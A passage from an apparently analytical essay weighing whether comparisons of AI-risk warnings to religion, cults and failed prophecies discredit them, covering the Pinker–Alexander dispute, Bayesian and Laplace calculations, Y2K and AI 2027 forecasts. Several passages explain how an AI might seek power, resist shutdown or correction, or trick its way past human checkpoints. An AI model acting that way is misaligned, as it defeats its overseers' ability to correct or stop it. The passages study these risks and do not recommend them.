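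Across the podcast's discussions of extinction, the two sides likewise differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. The method covers only public statements on one programme and does not establish who was right. But LeCun and Yampolskiy both gave reasons that other people can examine, which the labels "cult" and "denier" would not lead a listener to expect.

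## Does resemblance to a religion count against the claims about AI?

Scholars of religion were comparing AI with apocalyptic faith before "doomer" became a common insult. They first applied the comparison to people who looked forward to intelligent machines, and other writers later extended it to people who dread them. The resemblance is real in some ways, and it gives someone who knows little else about the warnings some reason to doubt them. It gives her much less reason once she has examined the arguments.

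### Salvation by machine

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2008) found three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular science books about robots and AI: alienation from this world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that people will receive purified bodies in which to live there. His main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

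In ancient texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, God is about to defeat the evil that makes good people suffer. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, showed how closely Moravec and Kurzweil follow this plot. In their version, the body causes the suffering, because brains learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Technological evolution, rather than God, guarantees rescue. Machines soon become far more intelligent than people, and people "upload" their minds into machines and live forever as software. Simulations bring back the dead, and intelligence eventually spreads through the universe, turning the universe into an enormous thinking computer. Most authors in this genre reject the God of the Bible, but Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest".

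These hopes of salvation, such as receiving a purified body, have no counterpart in forecasts of human extinction. Moravec even thought that "antisocial software would sell poorly", so companies would soon stop making it. He and Kurzweil share the belief of many people who now warn about AI that machines will soon overtake human intelligence, but the two groups disagree about what will happen next.

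Some writers have also compared fears about AI to religion. The Just Tech essay likens superintelligence to Gog and Magog, the enemies whose arrival leads to messianic redemption in Jewish thought. Geraci, in *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, had found both fear and attraction in stories about intelligent machines, a mixture that the theologian Rudolf Otto thought typical of encounters with the holy. But the parallel is looser for the warnings than for the hopes. One example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander wrote with several forecasters in 2025. In the ending that Pinker quotes, an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty before it exterminates humanity, whereas apocalyptic writers usually put the paradise after the catastrophe.

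Syed Mustafa Ali, of the Open University, objects that Geraci's focus on religion leaves out race. In *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024), he proposes studying the subject as "racialised political theology" instead. His earlier work linked talk of existential risk to "White Crisis", which he called a modern racial phenomenon with premodern religious origins. He argued that both belong to a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for keeping white people dominant when others challenge them.

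Unlike Geraci's work on Moravec and Kurzweil, Ali's critique addresses the warnings. But it is about whose interests they serve, and it could be correct even if the danger were real. To show that it also explains why researchers are afraid, Ali would need evidence about the researchers themselves, which a long history of similar themes can't provide. One example would be evidence that their fears vary with race among people who have the same training and information.

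Geraci set aside whether Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions were accurate. He argued that the public should debate the religious content of their books because it affects how people see robots and why they fund them. He contrasted the West with Japan, where Shinto attributes sacred power to manmade as well as natural objects, and its priests performed rituals when factories introduced robots. If people's expectations of AI depended mainly on the religion around them, that would be a reason to distrust those expectations. Geraci's comparison does not show whether they do, because he compared books and ceremonies, not Japanese and American researchers' judgements of the danger.

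### The community around Yudkowsky

The rationalist community also has some features of a religious movement in the way its members live and work together.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the community, left school after eighth grade and taught himself. He first wanted to build superintelligence, then decided that nobody knew how to give it the right goals, and has spent about two decades warning people about it. He attracted followers with the Sequences, a very long series of essays on how to think, and with a Harry Potter story of more than 600,000 words. Some of them took jobs at AI companies, hoping to make the companies safer. Members hold secular solstice ceremonies each winter, with songs and speeches, and many in the San Francisco Bay Area share houses, friends and employers. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, two of the large donors on Weiss-Blatt's map, have given money to Yudkowsky's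 research institute. A small violent group, the Zizians, emerged from the community's fringes.

*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, by the software engineer Duncan (2026), gives a hostile account of this history, with chapters called "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". He accused the community of fostering "abusive experiments" and "race science". He also argued that its past matters now that its "alumni" are asking the public to trust them about AI, and it is fair to raise that past for this reason.

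Other evidence does not fit the picture of a closed group devoted to its leader. Yudkowsky's p(doom) is about 99 per cent, while Alexander, probably the community's best-known writer after him, has put his own between one in five and one in three, which means humanity would probably survive. Members can also read dissent on their own websites. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its author gave up a belief held for about ten years. In *Book Review*, a sympathetic discussion of Tom Chivers's book about the rationalists, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them as about as welcoming of different genders and sexualities as a community could be. Even if the community is open as a whole, it could still contain harmful groups, such as a house or workplace where nobody dares to disagree.

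Yudkowsky himself argued in a 2007 essay, "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", that people naturally divide the world into insiders and outsiders, so any group with a cause will drift towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it. The cause needn't have a hidden flaw for this to happen. Knowing about the tendency did not make his own community immune to it. But if he is right, people with a true and important cause will drift in the same direction as people with a false one, so cultish behaviour is a poor way to tell them apart.

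### The genetic fallacy and the debunking argument

Someone who concludes that AI is safe because the people warning about it resemble a cult commits the genetic fallacy, rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) avoids this mistake. It looks for a common pattern behind the many technological apocalypses people have expected, but grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which needs separate evaluation.

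A debunking argument is a more careful argument that a belief lacks support because it came from a process insensitive to the truth. Suppose a woman looks at a clock, believes that it is ten past four, and then learns that the clock stopped yesterday. The clock no longer gives her a reason for the belief, because it would have shown the same time whatever the time was. But it may still be ten past four, and if she has also just heard the four o'clock news, she has good reason to think it is about that time.

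To debunk the AI warnings, a critic would have to show that something such as religious culture, social pressure or money caused the belief, and would have caused it whether or not the danger was real. The critic would also have to show that believers have no other good reasons for it. Geraci makes part of this case for beliefs about uploading and transcendent machines, which he calls "the result of" widespread Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic ideas. But religious ideas can influence a belief without being its only cause. Someone who grew up with the Book of Revelation may be quicker to see a catastrophe in a set of facts, and the facts may still support that conclusion.

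The campaign against AI safety groups in September 2026 relied on a debunking argument about money. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, summarised it as the claim that anyone who follows the money will find that the concerns "are not grounded in reality". He granted that well-funded interest groups deserve scepticism, but replied that industry insiders with motives of their own were promoting the attacks. That may be so, but neither the critics' motives nor the donors' can settle whether the concerns are well founded.

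The post on the Effective Altruism Forum contains a small case in which a debunking argument works. Its author read *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and adopted the community's view "almost by default". A belief acquired this way is weak evidence for anyone else, because the author might have absorbed a different view just as easily among different people. He changed his mind after reading the physicist David Deutsch on knowledge and creativity. That change is also weak evidence that the warnings are wrong, unless Deutsch's arguments are good.

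### How much should a resemblance change someone's mind?

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can show roughly how much a resemblance to a religion matters. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a listener gives the claim of catastrophic AI risk a 10 per cent chance of being true before she knows anything about the people making it. She then learns that they have cult-like features, such as a revered founder and rituals. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people making such a claim would have these features if the claim were false, and a 40 per cent chance if it were true.

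Imagine 1,000 claims of this kind. A hundred are true, and cult-like groups make 40 of those. Nine hundred are false, and cult-like groups make 540 of those. The listener is therefore dealing with one of 580 claims from cult-like groups, of which 40 are true:

(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.04 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 6.9 per cent

The resemblance should lower her probability by about a third. To lower it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the features would have to be 11 times as likely to accompany a false claim as a true one. Nobody has measured the real ratio. If Yudkowsky is right that every cause drifts towards cultishness, it could be close to one, and the features would hardly change her estimate. They could even count in favour of the claim, since people who had discovered a real threat to humanity might well band together and devote their lives to stopping it.

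The calculation also assumes that the listener hasn't looked at the arguments. Suppose cult-like features are more common among groups making false claims only because cult-like groups tend to tolerate bad arguments. Suppose also that a true claim has good arguments behind it with probability 0.6, and a false one with probability 0.2. Groups with good arguments have cult-like features with probability 0.2, and groups with bad arguments with probability 0.7. The probability of cult-like features is then 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, the same as before.

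If the listener now studies the arguments, her probability should rise to 25 per cent if she finds them good and fall to about 5 per cent if she finds them bad. She should not adjust it again for the rituals and the revered founder, because they were only a clue to the quality of the arguments, which she has now examined herself.

The case for AI catastrophe is long and partly technical, so few listeners can fully assess it themselves, and most rely to some extent on others who found it convincing. It then matters how those others came to be convinced. If they attended the same workshops, depend on the same donors or would lose their friends by disagreeing, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, if 100 people each estimate a quantity and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.2, a standard statistical formula shows that their average is only about as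 reliable as that of five independent people. A group whose doubters keep leaving will also look more and more unanimous, even if nobody finds new evidence.

Opinions from outside the group therefore count for more. The 2024 survey that Alexander cites drew on people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, a much wider group than the rationalists. Katja Grace, who led the survey, used to work for Yudkowsky, which is a reason to check how she chose the respondents and worded the questions, but her past job doesn't make the respondents his followers. Sceptics should be checked for shared ties too, since ten doubtful engineers at one AI company have the same employer and probably some of the same friends.

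### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, a public quarrel between Alexander and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker mixed arguments about AI with complaints about the people making them. Pinker had supported Alexander in 2020, when *The New York Times* planned to publish Alexander's real name. He and Sam Altman of OpenAI were among more than 6,000 people who signed a petition on Alexander's behalf, according to Lewis-Kraus (2020).

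On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, writing that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he thought such debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He suggested betting on verifiable predictions instead. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth. He said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable", and he wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage. He still answered Pinker's arguments before discussing his conduct.

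Pinker's first argument was that the doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity running from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that he needs only a common-sense comparison. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He added that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of that point.

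He also offered evidence that "more intelligent" is a meaningful description. Human mental abilities tend to rise and fall together, which is the basis of IQ tests, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Likewise, the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast political events best, often without specific training in each skill.

Alexander then reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had joined a dispute over whether larger language models would stop making simple mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Aaronson, who also took part, recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. By October 2026, Alexander could point out that GPT-4 had handled the addition and that an internal OpenAI model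 had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander was clearly right that AI would keep improving, but he stretched one piece of evidence. In 2023 Pinker said he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", which is a weaker claim than that it would not improve. Part of Pinker's argument also holds, because a machine that reasons better than any scientist must still wait for the results of experiments, and that could slow down an AI trying to take over. Alexander's argument does not require the machine to know everything, so the two men still disagree about how much power a large but incomplete advantage in intelligence would bring.

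In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), Pinker also objected to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns people into raw material. He argued that nobody would build a machine with that single goal, since even his food processor has a safety guard. He accused people who spread fear of AI of a "two-step", in which they imagine a technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that it needs them.

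This is a good objection to any scenario that assumes careless designers. But engineers who put a guard on a food processor know what the blade does and where a hand might go. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers lack this kind of knowledge, because they grow a system through training instead of assembling it from parts they understand. If they are right, developers could want a safeguard and not know how to build one.

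Pinker also challenges the idea that a very intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduces a podcast interview with him by asking, among other questions, "Does greater intelligence come with a desire for power?" This is a strong challenge to the idea that machines become ambitious as they get smarter, but the usual argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and impossible to achieve after someone has switched the machine off. An AI could therefore seek power and resist shutdown as a means to a dull goal. This reasoning does not show that real AI systems will plan that way, which people have to find out by testing them.

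Pinker is scornful of numerical odds. In his reply of 23 November, he said Alexander's estimate made AI catastrophe more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028, and he called such figures "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard by Robbins (2026). He is right that Alexander didn't calculate his range from past cases. But Pinker's own view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous" also expresses a very low probability, which he can't have calculated from past cases either. Pinker also said that *AI 2027* gives 2027, then six weeks away, as the most likely year. The passage he quotes puts the extermination in mid-2030, so 2027 cannot be that scenario's date for the end of humanity.

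The two men also disagree about what Pinker had said earlier. Alexander accused him of saying, or boosting others who said, that rationalists fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that people should laugh them out of the room. Pinker said this puzzled him. He apologised for any offence, praised Alexander's integrity, and said he had never criticised him or called him names. He wrote that he had mainly contributed arguments, and that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person.

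Both accounts could be largely accurate. Pinker may have passed on other people's insults about a group Alexander belongs to without ever insulting Alexander personally. Pinker can defend calling a scenario "preposterous" by distinguishing between ideas and people, but that distinction would not excuse a remark about someone's sex or home life.

Those remarks encourage listeners to ignore certain people, but they are debunking arguments without the necessary evidence. A critic who thinks that being male explains the fear should show that women who know the same arguments are less convinced. One who objects to unconventional lifestyles should explain how they distort judgement, perhaps because someone who changed her mind about AI would lose her partner and her home as well as her job.

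Alexander once gave similar advice about Pinker, telling readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI to treat him as a "black box" that produces ideas for them to evaluate (quoted in *Steven Pinker*, an online page of quotations). By that standard, Pinker's conduct in 2026 does not affect whether he is right about intelligence, though it may matter to his reputation.

### Popular objections on their merits

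A critic can reject the warnings without mentioning religion. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rewrote three objections common in the media as numbered premises with a conclusion, then checked whether each argument held up. They did this because academics had published little careful scepticism about the warnings. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. Sceptical readers therefore have a reason to check the premises, and the numbering makes that easy.

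Swoboda and colleagues divided the distraction argument, which *Nature*'s editorial had made, into several supposed effects, including more investment in AI and more laws about future systems. They asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is evidence against the idea that future dangers had taken over the agenda.

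They concluded that the argument was largely unsupported, though they accepted that some distraction could occur. Their evidence rules out complete neglect of present harms. It is less useful against the milder charge that talk of extinction takes some attention away from those harms, because nobody knows how many more bills on present harms Newsom would have signed without such talk.

The argument from human frailty is that AI is dangerous only when people are careless, ignorant or malicious. If so, governments can deal with those failings, which they have reason to do anyway, without spending much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues responded that separate teams could each behave responsibly and still produce something dangerous when others combined their work. A defender could call that a human failing too, but then every technological accident would count as one,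 and the argument would no longer help anyone decide what to do. People may also have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

The checkpoints argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI before it can kill them. They could refuse to build it, keep it away from weapons or turn it off. An AI would also depend on people for electricity and computer chips. Some critics compare this to people's dependence on plants for oxygen. According to Robbins, Pinker makes a similar point in his November essay, and Alexander answers that people will hand over the power themselves.

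Swoboda and colleagues doubted that any checkpoint would be much use after superintelligence arrives. A superintelligence, by definition, far exceeds people in nearly everything, including planning and persuasion, so it could probably talk or trick its way past a checkpoint. Their reply depends heavily on that definition, and Pinker denies that intelligence works that way. Alexander's answer assumes less, because people could give an ordinary, imperfect AI control of power stations just because it ran them cheaply.

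Pinker's advice about any imaginary "Doomsday Computer" that was malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof was "don't build one". Yudkowsky and Soares give much the same advice in the title of their book. Pinker thinks nobody would want to build such a machine, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to build one by mistake unless governments stop them.

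## Do failed doomsday predictions make the next one less credible?

Some critics dismiss warnings about AI without discussing AI, because so many earlier warnings of disaster did not come true. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial from the American opinion site Issues & Insights, makes this argument in response to Jacob Coxon's resignation. It groups Coxon's warning with one from Greta Thunberg in 2018 and one from the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who said in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. The editors write that they would be concerned about AI if they had not already heard "countless predictions" of this kind from experts.

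*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a longer list of failed predictions that includes the population bomb, peak oil and the energy crisis. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since a person who has heard many false alarms should trust the next one less. How much less depends on what the earlier forecasters said and how closely their cases resemble the case of AI.

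### What Ehrlich predicted

Ehrlich, who made his name at Stanford studying butterflies, predicted in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" whatever emergency programmes anyone started. Jacob quotes this forecast, the book's best known, in *The Bomb That Fizzled*.

Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and the Sahel killed millions of people in that decade, not hundreds of millions. The 1970 version was even further off, because only about 50 million people a year died of all causes in the 1970s, so starvation could not have killed 100 million a year. The world's population has more than doubled since then, yet Washington Free Beacon's *Insect-ifying Humanity* argues that food is less scarce now than when there were 4.5 billion fewer people. Farmers had adopted high-yielding wheat and rice and used more fertiliser and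 irrigation, and birth rates had fallen.

Ehrlich could not claim that his warning had prevented the famines, because he had said no programme could. He never fully disowned the book. MasterResource, a blog hostile to him, quotes him as still proud of it, though he wished he had written more about overconsumption, women's rights and racism. According to Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, he thought his only error was in the dates. But his forecast was specifically about the 1970s, so that error was enough to make it wrong.

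Other entries on the critics' lists are less clear failures. Thunberg's five years were a deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not a date for extinction. The Issues & Insights editors also cite President Carter, who warned in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s. He was describing what would happen if demand kept growing by 5 per cent a year, which it did not. CSIS counts a 2019 claim that the next pandemic would kill "tens of millions" as a false alarm because Covid-19 killed 7 million, but that figure covers only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so the warning was much closer to the truth than Ehrlich's.

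The editors also made Coxon's claim stronger. They open by writing that he said AI "can" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but in the post they quote, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could". His warning has not failed yet, because the decade has at least three years left.

### Counting the failures

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to turn a record of failures into a probability. Suppose that every prediction of doom has the same unknown chance *x* of coming true, and that before seeing any results, a person considers all values of *x* from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the chance is *x*, then *n* predictions in a row will fail with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Averaging *x* over all its possible values, with each weighted by how well it fits the record, gives:

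∫*x*(1 − *x*)ⁿ d*x* ÷ ∫(1 − *x*)ⁿ d*x* = 1/(*n* + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, after 50 failed predictions and no successes, the chance that the next prediction is true is 1/52, or about 1.9 per cent. The chance is 8.3 per cent after 10 failures and 0.2 per cent after 500. Each failure lowers the probability, but no number of failures reduces it to zero.

These figures depend on the starting assumption. The rule gives the first prediction of doom a 50 per cent chance of coming true, which most people would consider far too high. Another common starting assumption, which treats values near 0 and 1 as more likely, gives about 1 per cent after 50 failures instead of 1.9 per cent.

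A much larger problem is choosing the reference class, the set of past cases to count. Including every dated religious prophecy may add hundreds of failures, while including only warnings from scientists gives fewer cases and some successes. Two successes in 20 cases, for example, would raise the estimate to 3/22, or about 14 per cent. People who fear AI might prefer to count encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one, such as those between modern humans and the other kinds of human that disappeared as modern humans spread. That class suggests a high risk, but critics would deny that AI belongs in it.

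Some failed predictions are more relevant to AI than others. Taft (2026), in *Dang It, We Missed 'Doomsday' Again*, marked the passing of a doomsday that scientists had predicted in 1960. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a curve to past population growth, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate began to fall within about a decade of their prediction. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion also extend accelerating curves, so they can learn more from von Foerster's mistake than from a medieval prophet's.

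The rule also treats each failure as separate evidence. Ehrlich's forecasts of 1968 and 1970 came from the same theory, so they are closer to one failure than to two. They are also a better reason to distrust Ehrlich than to distrust Coxon, who has different evidence and a different subject.

### What survivors cannot observe

Humanity's survival is also difficult to use as evidence because if an earlier catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. People who look back will find no past human extinction whether the danger was small or large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this blind spot an "anthropic shadow".

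Suppose that humanity has survived 50 dangerous episodes, and that the chance of extinction was either 10 per cent in each or 0.1 per cent in each. The probability of surviving all 50 is about 0.5 per cent in the first case and 95 per cent in the second. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, it favours the lower risk by about 185 to one. The observation-selection argument holds that it favours neither, because humanity had to survive for anyone to ask the question.

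Critics of this argument often use the philosopher John Leslie's story of a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty expert marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he could still reasonably conclude that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is evidence that the episodes were not very dangerous. Defenders reply that the prisoner existed before the shots and knew that he might die, whereas people alive today owe their existence to the survival of everyone before them. Philosophers have not settled whether the comparison holds.

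The dispute makes little difference to the editors' argument. A famine that killed 200 million people would have left survivors to notice it, so Ehrlich's failure counts against his theory as any failed prediction would. Survival is weak evidence about AI simply because no earlier generation lived with machines of this kind.

### The millennium bug

A prediction can also fail because people act on the warning. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. Repairs cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide by common estimates, and very little went wrong when the date came.

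Some people concluded that the danger of the Y2K bug had been exaggerated, because Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less than the United States or Britain without suffering, and many small firms had waited to see what broke. Engineers who had done the repairs answered that those countries depended less on old computer systems and benefited from corrected software made elsewhere. Some uncorrected faults did cause harm. In Sheffield, a computer got women's ages wrong, and a hospital laboratory wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

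Both sides may be partly right. Banks and hospitals had good reason to repair their systems in advance, but some organisations probably spent more on prevention than fixing faults afterwards would have cost.

Breakpoint, a Christian commentary site, complains that prophets of disaster can claim to be right whatever happens, since if no disaster comes they can say "thank God you listened!" They deserve credit for preventing a disaster only if they have evidence, besides its absence, that the danger was real. Programmers who warned about the Y2K bug had such evidence because they could set a computer's clock forward and watch the software fail. Scientists who warned of ozone depletion could similarly measure the chemicals responsible. If governments slow AI down and no catastrophe follows, people who called for the slowdown will need similar evidence, perhaps from experiments in which AI systems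 resisted correction.

### When a small probability is enough

Even if the probability of an AI catastrophe were Laplace's 1.9 per cent, governments would not necessarily be right to ignore it. Weather forecasters use a cost-loss rule for such decisions. If a precaution costs *C* and would avoid a loss of *L*, a person who wants to minimise expected cost should take it when the probability of the disaster, *p*, is greater than *C*/*L*.

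Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise do $1 trillion of damage. It is worth buying if the chance of that catastrophe is above 1 per cent. At 1.9 per cent, it prevents $19 billion of damage on average. But if the programme has only a one in ten chance of working, the threshold rises to 10 per cent, and a 1.9 per cent risk no longer justifies the spending. Critics who doubt that a proposed law would make AI safer therefore have a good objection even if they accept the estimate of the risk.

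The rule gives strange results when the possible loss is enormous. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, before counting any future generations. A $10 billion programme that was sure to prevent extinction would be worthwhile even if the probability of extinction were only one in 8 million. Almost any story about the end of the world could pass that test, including an invented one. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thief who carries no weapon but promises his victim an astronomical reward or punishment.

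One reply is that the stakes can be huge on both sides. A halt to AI might prevent an extinction, but it might also delay a defence against a deadly pandemic or help to create the tyranny that Peter Thiel fears. Anyone who lets tiny probabilities justify a halt must also let them count against it. Another reply is to demand good evidence for any number before using it in the rule. Carl Sagan, who warned of nuclear winter, thought that apocalyptic predictions should meet a higher standard of evidence than others. A person can accept a low threshold for *p* and still insist on evidence for the estimate of *p*.

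Most prominent people who warn about AI do not rely on tiny probabilities. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris saw "maybe 20%" as the probability that problems with misaligned AI would stop people going about their lives normally within the coming year. The reasons he included were death, enslavement and side effects such as a major war. If he is right, almost any reasonable estimate of the loss would justify strong action. Critics who oppose such action because they think catastrophe is improbable have to argue that 20 per cent is far too high.

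### What believers do when the date passes

The most famous study of failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed extraterrestrials sent her messages. Martin predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and told her followers flying saucers would rescue them before it came.

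No saucers came. Early that morning Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then rushed to the newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they see. Believers who had sacrificed jobs and reputations could relieve it by persuading others that they had been right.

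In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) checked this story against newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive and found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Martin said aliens had ordered her to spread the news, and her follower Charles Laughead had sent announcements to more than 50 editors and publishers. The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, yet the psychologists described this as a period of little recruiting. When she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half on 18 December, they presented this as vigorous recruiting.

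The researchers had also interfered. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he came back and announced that his doubts had gone. One observer invented a prophetic dream about a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation.

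The group soon broke up. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect" a saucer to pick her up physically, and she didn't defend the prediction in any of the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly concluded that every major claim in the book was false and that its authors knew it.

Kelly's evidence about the recruiting and the interference is strong, because much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. His claim that the group's belief died is less convincing. Laughead suggested afterwards that perhaps their spirits had been lifted, which sounds like an attempt to rescue the prophecy by changing its meaning. The historian Aaron Gulyas, interviewed for The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, said that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs had deepened, and he doubted that flaws in one study did much damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance. Kelly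 replies that a general belief in UFOs doesn't count, because Festinger's claim was about this particular prophecy.

Studies of other groups mostly support Kelly. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group past its predicted date found that most members kept their faith but did not try harder to win converts. A failed prophecy left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argued that most groups collapse after a prophecy fails. He thought scholars had overestimated survival because surviving groups are easier to find and study. He also found that groups did better if they had based their prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than a leader's private revelations.

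Pessimists Archive calls Yudkowsky a "doomsday cultist" and predicts that he will never admit to being wrong. Some people do refuse to admit that their predictions failed, as Ehrlich arguably did. But the best-known evidence that believers become more fervent after a failed prediction is now in serious doubt, so critics have to look at how the people they accuse handle the dates they predicted.

### The dates in *AI 2027*

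The *AI 2027* forecasters have left an unusually detailed record of their predictions. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for very advanced AI to arrive (the mode). Their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at 50 per cent, were later. A person can give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think very advanced AI will probably arrive after it.

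Newspapers often missed this difference. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that journalists had compared the forecasters' old mode with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. The complaint is fair, but a group that puts a year in a title should expect readers to take it as the prediction.

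| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Full automation of coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had also changed their minds a great deal before 2025. In 2018 Kokotajlo's estimates implied a median of about 2070, and by the end of 2022 his median was 2027. The later dates of early 2026 came partly from a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved the dates earlier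 again because AI coding agents had improved faster than expected.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made their largest recent change to their timelines on 10 November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. They meant AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

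Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, an independent evaluator that had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the increase in speed. Multiplying the extra 0.9 by 0.8 gives about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

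That conclusion is less secure than the precise figure suggests. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions. At 1.1, the same 80 per cent would leave AI with almost no effect on the pace. METR also removed the evidence for its view that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change from the public version. The revision also shows that the forecasters' own model did badly. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4 per cent.

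These forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later and explained why, unlike someone who postpones a prophecy each time it fails. But frequent revision makes it easy to remember whichever version turned out best, so a fair assessment has to judge them by what they wrote on a particular date.

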